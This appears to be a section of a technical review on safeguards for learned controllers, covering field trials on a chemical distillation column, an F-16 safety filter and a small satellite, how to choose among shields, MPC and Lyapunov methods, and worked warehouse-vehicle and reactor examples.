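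### Thirty-five days on a distillation column

At a JSR chemical plant in Japan, a learned policy directly controlled part of a distillation column, without an ordinary controller underneath. Yokogawa (2022), which built the system, reports that it ran for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Operators had previously set the valves by hand because existing controllers could not cope with sudden changes in the weather.

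The policy learned in a simulator built from the plant's design data. Engineers then compared its decisions with past records, including periods when something had gone wrong, and with live data. They also asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. During the trial, the plant kept its interlocks and emergency shutdown systems. Staff monitored the process and had a plan in case the policy malfunctioned.

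All the products met the required standard. Yokogawa says that "basically, no human intervention was required", so there may have been a few interventions, but the company does not give a count or mention a proof. The safeguards were supervision, the shutdown systems and the operators' ability to run the column by hand.

The controller held the liquid level through five weeks of winter weather, which is good practical evidence that it is stable around one operating point. Statistically, those 840 hours without a failure support a mean time between failures of more than about 280 hours, or 12 days. Yokogawa (2023) later announced that an ENEOS Materials chemical plant had officially adopted the technology, which is a sign of the customer's confidence but adds no failure data.

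### A fighter aircraft with a pilot on board

Learned controllers have flown the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions flights for a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, and a neural network that a team prepared for live autonomous flight within six months. In this kind of test, according to *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a safety pilot on board is the last line of defence, and the test limits leave that pilot enough room to recover the aircraft.

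A human pilot, rather than a learned policy, flew the best-documented flights of a proved filter on this aircraft. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 tests over five flights in September 2024. The pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and load factor, which is the force on the pilot in multiples of gravity (g).

Their filter simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees, and computes the smallest safety margin h along it. It then sends the aircraft a mixture of two commands:

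u = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−βh).

Far from a limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies freely. When h reaches 0, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. The constant β sets how early the backup begins to take effect. The proof covers a simplified model with eight state variables and no wind.

In the reported tests, the aircraft respected the altitude limits and stayed out of the forbidden airspace, but its load factor exceeded the 4 g limit by fractions of a g. The filter had capped only the commanded load factor. That would have been enough in the model, where the aircraft follows a command with a simple lag and never overshoots, but the real response was more complicated. In effect, the model failed a conformance check. Singletary and colleagues propose a lower cap or a more accurate model of the response.

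When the pilot kept pushing towards an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed gently as control passed back and forth between pilot and backup. The theorem guarantees that the aircraft stays inside the safe set, but not that it settles. Near the floor, the filter also stepped in earlier than it needed to. One test ended when the pilot took over and disengaged the filter.

Even if all 14 tests count as clean, they support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 19%. That figure understates their value, because the pilot was trying to break the limits, which put much more demand on the filter than an ordinary flight would.

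The evidence for combining the filter with a learned policy is weaker. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) places a related filter over a network trained by reinforcement learning, but does so in a simulation of the X-62A.

### Turning a satellite in orbit

An earlier European project, HOPAS, was meant to add a learned correction to a satellite's ordinary controller, but it ran the full loop only in simulation and on the ground. Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) report in *LeLaR* what they believe is the first success in orbit. Their satellite, InnoCube, weighs 4.2 kg and turns by speeding up or slowing down three small wheels. A policy trained entirely in simulation chose the wheel torques once a second. In its first run, on 30 October 2025, it brought the satellite within 1 degree of the target on every axis after 114 seconds.

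A program called the Safety Cage limited the speed and torque of the wheels. If the satellite turned faster than 20 degrees per second about any axis, the program would switch off the policy and send no further commands. Unlike an aircraft, InnoCube can idle safely, because its solar panels supply enough power even when it tumbles. Operators supervised the first runs live, while the satellite was in radio contact. Later runs lasted at most 15 minutes and were unattended, so the Safety Cage was the immediate safeguard.

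In two series in December, the policy completed all 13 turns to within 1 degree. The seven turns in the first series took 44 to 96 seconds each, compared with 14 to 38 in simulation. Unlike the simulated wheels, the real ones could take up to 20 seconds to respond after being switched on, and they sometimes did not respond to commands near zero speed. InnoCube's ordinary controller reached the same accuracy in only 5 of 13 turns, but its designers had tuned it for a mission with much looser requirements.

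Djebko and colleagues had no proof of stability and name formal verification as future work. The Safety Cage never intervened, so the runs did not test its switch to idling. The 13 turns are direct evidence that the policy converges from those starting positions. But the satellite estimated its direction by adding up gyroscope readings, so a slow drift in the gyroscope could have turned the satellite away from the target without an error appearing in the records.

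The 15-minute limit can also hide a slower kind of instability. InnoCube is unexpectedly magnetic, with a moment of 0.459 A·m² along one axis. The coil that counteracts this supplies only about 0.35 A·m², leaving about 24% of the moment, just within the 25% error that the training allowed for. In a magnetic field of 40 microtesla, typical at that height, the remainder produces a torque of up to 4.4 millionths of a newton metre. If this torque always acted in the same direction, the wheel with the strictest speed limit would reach it in about 16 minutes and could then absorb no more. But the field changes direction along the orbit, so the build-up should be slower. For longer operation, the magnetic coils have to slow the wheels down from time to time, and Djebko and colleagues plan to test a learned controller for that next.

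## Choosing and combining the approaches

All the field trials combined several safeguards. The distillation column had shutdown systems and staff monitoring it, and the X-62A had a filter and a safety pilot. Choosing safeguards in a fixed order helps because an early choice often rules out other methods before their cost matters.

### The decisions in order

1. Must violations be impossible, or only rare? Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, separate limits on a total, such as the energy an electric car uses before it reaches a charger, from limits that apply at every step. Constrained reinforcement learning suits a total, but usually controls only its average, so some cars would still run flat. A limit that the plant may never break needs a hard guarantee from a shield, a robust planner or a proved Lyapunov region with no forbidden state in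 it.
2. Must the plant converge, or only avoid harm? A cleaning robot may wander for ever if it hits nothing. A reactor's temperature has to settle, and a shield alone doesn't ensure that.
3. Is there a model with error bounds? A crude model with firm bounds is worth more here than an accurate one with unknown errors, because the proof uses the bounds. The number of state variables matters too. Krasowski and colleagues put the practical limit for Hamilton-Jacobi grids at about four.
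4. Is there a working controller? It can serve as the fallback and as the standard to beat, but the engineer has to know from which states it recovers.
5. How much time is there per decision? The slowest calculation has to fit into the control cycle, so an average time is not enough.
6. Can a person see the danger in time? If not, an overseer can still deal with slow problems, such as a robot that is stuck. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez consider a means of human intervention mandatory in every real application, though they don't think it makes a system safe by itself. A stop button also helps only if stopping is safe, which it isn't for an aircraft.

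| Approach | Knowledge required | Guarantee | Work before use | Computation in use | Loss of performance | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human overseer | What danger looks like | None | Training the operator | None, but constant attention | Slow operation, false alarms | Late reaction, fatigue |
| Finite shield | All states and transitions that matter for safety | Hard or probabilistic | Writing and solving the model | Table lookup | Detours and idling | Missing transition, misread state |
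| Continuous shield | Equations of motion with error bounds | Hard within the bounds | Finding an invariant set | From one formula to a reachable-set calculation | Unused margin near the limit | No permitted action, chattering |
| Switching or added controller | A controller that works from known states | Convergence under conditions, but no protection from forbidden states | Little, if the controller exists | Small | Old controller does much of the work | Harmful switching, oversized correction |
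| MPC | Model, error bounds, terminal set | Limits and stability for a fixed design | Terminal set and margins | Optimisation at every step | Margins, short horizon | No valid plan, late solver |
| Lyapunov certificate | Equations of motion | Convergence, or arrival near the target, from a proved region | Hours of training and checking | None beyond the policy | Only provable policies qualify | Plant leaves the proved region |

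*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) compares the continuous filters. Reachability needs the most computation before use, and a predictive filter needs the most during use. A barrier function is easier to obtain than a reachability grid but usually covers only part of the safe region. Reachability filters that act only near the boundary often make the plant chatter or behave too cautiously, according to *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (2026). Barrier functions can be short-sighted, and *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) says reachability reduces this problem by looking ahead over a horizon.

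### Comparisons on the same tasks

Few researchers have tested rival approaches on the same system. Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) built *safe-control-gym* to allow such comparisons, using simulated cart-poles and quadrotors with shared limits and disturbances. Earlier benchmarks had no common interface for control and reinforcement-learning researchers, according to *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021), a review by Brunke and colleagues. Kushwaha and Biron still considered *safe-control-gym* the most suitable benchmark in 2025.

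One of the controllers, GP-MPC, plans with a model that it corrects using a Gaussian process. Its initial model overestimated the plant's parameters by 150%, yet PPO and SAC needed about 1,000 seconds of simulated experience to match how well GP-MPC performed before it had learned anything. GP-MPC then reached its best performance with a tenth of their data or less. Once trained, all three balanced the cart-pole about equally well.

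Violations followed a similar pattern. GP-MPC and a barrier filter with a learned correction made violations rare with much less data than PPO with a learned safety layer, but all three finished with similar levels of violations. The prior model therefore helped most early in training.

The order also depended on the disturbance. A changed pole length affected the model-based controllers less than the model-free policies. A policy trained against an adversary coped well with noise on the force, but less well with a wrong pole length. (These are results from 2021 on small plants, and Yuan and colleagues did not fully tune the learning algorithms.)

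Later comparisons agree that the quality of the model can determine whether MPC or reinforcement learning performs better. The survey *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that MPC did better in most studies with a known model, by less than 4% of the cost in two cases and 16% in another. Reinforcement learning did better in studies with poor models, but those studies didn't try robust control. In *Dynamics-Invariant Quadrotor Control using Scale-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a learned controller that adapts to the aircraft beat an MPC that used a wrong model throughout, so the comparison was hardly fair. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2025) reports similar problems in quadrotor research, where several studies either omitted a classical controller from the comparison or left out essential parts of it.

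The choice between a learned controller and model predictive control (MPC) can also depend on the size of the disturbance. *Quadrotor Morpho-Transition* (2025) compares the two on a drone that changes shape in the air. The learned controller rejected small disturbances more reliably, but MPC recovered from large ones that the learned controller could not handle. An average over mostly small disturbances would have hidden this difference.

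*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) makes the closest comparison of shields, giving three of them the same backup policy. Backup CBF changes the action just enough to keep the backup possible. Model predictive shielding allows one more step if the backup would work afterwards. Gatekeeper looks for the longest time the original controller can run before switching safely to the backup.

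In one task, a robot had to get through a hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway moved through it at twice the robot's top speed. The only place to avoid the obstacle was a pocket in the side wall. Backup CBF and model predictive shielding kept the robot safe, but it repeatedly retreated to the pocket and never reached the goal. With gatekeeper, the robot waited for the obstacle to pass the first time and then got through. On a simulated highway, the car finished with all three shields. Each result comes from five trials.

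On the highway, Backup CBF's computing time averaged 27.9 milliseconds, over half of the 50-millisecond cycle, while the other two took less than 4 milliseconds.

In the hallway, gatekeeper checked up to 10 seconds of normal driving followed by 12 seconds of backup, so its success depended on an accurate prediction of the obstacle's position for up to 22 seconds. It is reasonable to expect such a prediction for a machine on a timetable, but not for a person.

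None of these comparisons includes a human overseer or a formally verified Lyapunov certificate. The table's rows for those two approaches come from separate studies of different plants.

### A warehouse vehicle among people

Suppose a vehicle learns its routes on a known grid of 20,000 half-metre cells where people are walking about. No controller can rule out every contact, so the usual aim is passive safety, meaning that the vehicle has stopped before any contact occurs. This should be a hard constraint.

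The map is known and a person's walking speed has a plausible bound, so there is a usable model. The actions are few, so a finite shield with masking fits well. A predictive filter is less attractive because, as Krasowski and colleagues note, moving people are not easy to include in the robust MPC filters they reviewed.

If the vehicle drives at 1.5 m/s, brakes at 1.5 m/s² and takes 0.2 seconds to react, it needs 1.05 m and 1.2 seconds to stop. A person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 1.92 m in that time, so the vehicle must start braking when the gap is about 3 m. At half the speed, a gap of 1.5 m is enough. If its sensors reach only 1.5 m into a side aisle, the vehicle has to slow to 0.75 m/s, because the shield must assume that someone is just out of sight.

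The shield can keep its model small by treating each person separately and using only their position relative to the vehicle. A window of 5 m in each direction has 441 cells, so with four headings and four speeds this model has 7,056 states. A joint model would have 320,000 states for the vehicle alone, 6.4 billion with one person and 128 trillion with two. The shield permits an action only if it is safe with respect to the map and to every person nearby. Such a combination can fail if each check permits a different action, leaving no action that passes them all. Here braking passes every check, provided the engineer defines every safe set as the states from which braking is enough.

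The remaining problem is that the vehicle may obey the shield and stand still all day in a busy aisle, as the robot in the hallway nearly did. A simple remedy is for the vehicle to plan another route after a fixed wait and then call an operator, who has plenty of time to respond because the vehicle is stationary.

This combination doesn't cover a person the sensors miss, a wet floor or a falling load. Someone running at 3 m/s would need a gap of 4.7 m. If records showed that people often run, the engineer would have to lower the vehicle's speed or enlarge the gap. If the vehicle spent much of the day waiting, a probabilistic shield built from recorded walking patterns might be worth its weaker guarantee, though separate aisles for people could well be cheaper. A vehicle that leaves the grid and steers freely would need a continuous shield.

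### A heated reactor with a good PID controller

In the second case, a PID controller reliably holds a reactor at 150 °C, and the company hopes that learning will save energy. The temperature has to converge, but the model of the reactor is poor, which rules out a Youla controller and makes a stability proof from MPC or a Lyapunov function worth little. The controller can take seconds to make each decision, and operators can watch it.

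The easiest step is to tune the PID controller before replacing any of it. Schoellig and colleagues describe doing this with Bayesian optimisation, which needs few experiments because there are few numbers to set. In their cart-pole example with one gain, it found a nearly optimal value after five trials. A PID controller with the wrong gains can be unstable, even though they list the guarantee as inherited from the controller's structure, so the search should stay within gains that the engineers have tested.

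If that misses possible savings, a learned policy can choose the PID controller's target temperature, much as the agent did in the cooling trials. CALF is less suitable. Osinenko and colleagues name PID as a possible fallback for it, but their proof requires the fallback to recover the system from every state, and a reactor may have states from which no controller can recover it.

Suppose a reaction gives off 20 kilowatts of heat at 150 °C, its heat output doubles with every 10-degree rise, and the cooling system can remove at most 60 kilowatts. Above about 166 °C, the reaction produces heat faster than the cooling system can remove it. If the temperature can rise by another 8 degrees after an emergency trip, the trip must act by about 158 °C, even if the vessel could withstand 180 °C. These bounds are enough to set the trip, although the model is far too crude for planning.

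They also limit the policy. Suppose the PID controller overshoots by 30% of any change in its target. Raising the target from 150 to 155 °C then makes the temperature peak at 156.5 °C, which is acceptable, but raising it from 145 to 155 °C produces a peak of 158 °C and sets off the trip. The policy therefore needs a limit on the size of each change as well as on the target, and it should wait for the temperature to settle between changes.

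The trip needs its own thermometer, because a shared sensor that read too low would give the policy, the PID controller and the trip the same wrong temperature. This arrangement does not protect product quality or prevent slow fouling of the vessel. The choice would change if new tests produced a model whose error bounds held on fresh records, because robust MPC could then run closer to the limits. If the tuned PID controller already achieved most of the saving, the learned policy would not be worth its risk.

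### When safeguards block each other

Two safeguards that each work on their own can fail when combined. Suppose a robot can move in any direction at any speed, and its target is the origin. From position (x, y), a stabilising controller sends it straight to the target with velocity (−x, −y). A wall stands across its path at x = 3, from y = −1 to y = 1, and a barrier-function filter keeps the robot from hitting it. A robot that starts at (6, 0.5) drives up to the wall, where the filter removes the motion into the wall and leaves the sideways motion −y. The robot then converges to (3, 0), the middle of the wall, and never reaches the target.

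The usual Lyapunov function for this controller is the squared distance to the target. At (3, 0), every action that lowers it points into the wall, so no action satisfies both the Lyapunov and barrier conditions. Relaxing the Lyapunov condition keeps the robot safe but leaves it stuck, while relaxing the barrier condition would send it through the wall. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a study of unwanted resting points like this one, endless cycles and unbounded motion in barrier filters.

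Replacing the straight-line distance with the length of the shortest route around the wall fixes this. From (3, 0), that route runs 1 m along the wall and then about 3.2 m from the wall's end to the goal, so moving sideways shortens it. A controller can follow this route without taking any action that the filter forbids.

Safety limits can also conflict. Suppose the warehouse vehicle carries a tall load, and a second filter limits braking to 1 m/s² so that the load doesn't tip. If this filter acts last, the 3 m gap is too short, and the vehicle is still moving at about 0.6 m/s when it reaches the person. If the collision shield acts last, the load may fall. Neither order guarantees both limits, so the engineer has to compute one safe set that satisfies both, which here means a gap of 4.1 m.

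Such conflicts often show up when an optimiser finds no solution. *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control* (2026) compares four methods for controlling a ground robot. A planner with a barrier filter broke the safety limit 8 times because the filter's quadratic program had no solution, while the other three methods never broke it.

A controller that stores past errors can also cause problems when it takes over from another. Suppose a learned policy sets the reactor's heater directly and holds the temperature 2 degrees below the PID controller's target for ten minutes. The PID controller's running total of the error grows by 20 degree-minutes. If its gain is 1% of heater power per degree-minute, it takes over with 20% too much power. The program should freeze or reset the total while another controller is running the heater.

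Before combining a shield with a fallback controller, an engineer can test the two together without the learned policy, starting from many states in the safe set. If the shield ever changes the fallback's action, the proof of convergence no longer applies to the combination. Even if the shield never does so in these tests, they don't replace a proof that the two are compatible.
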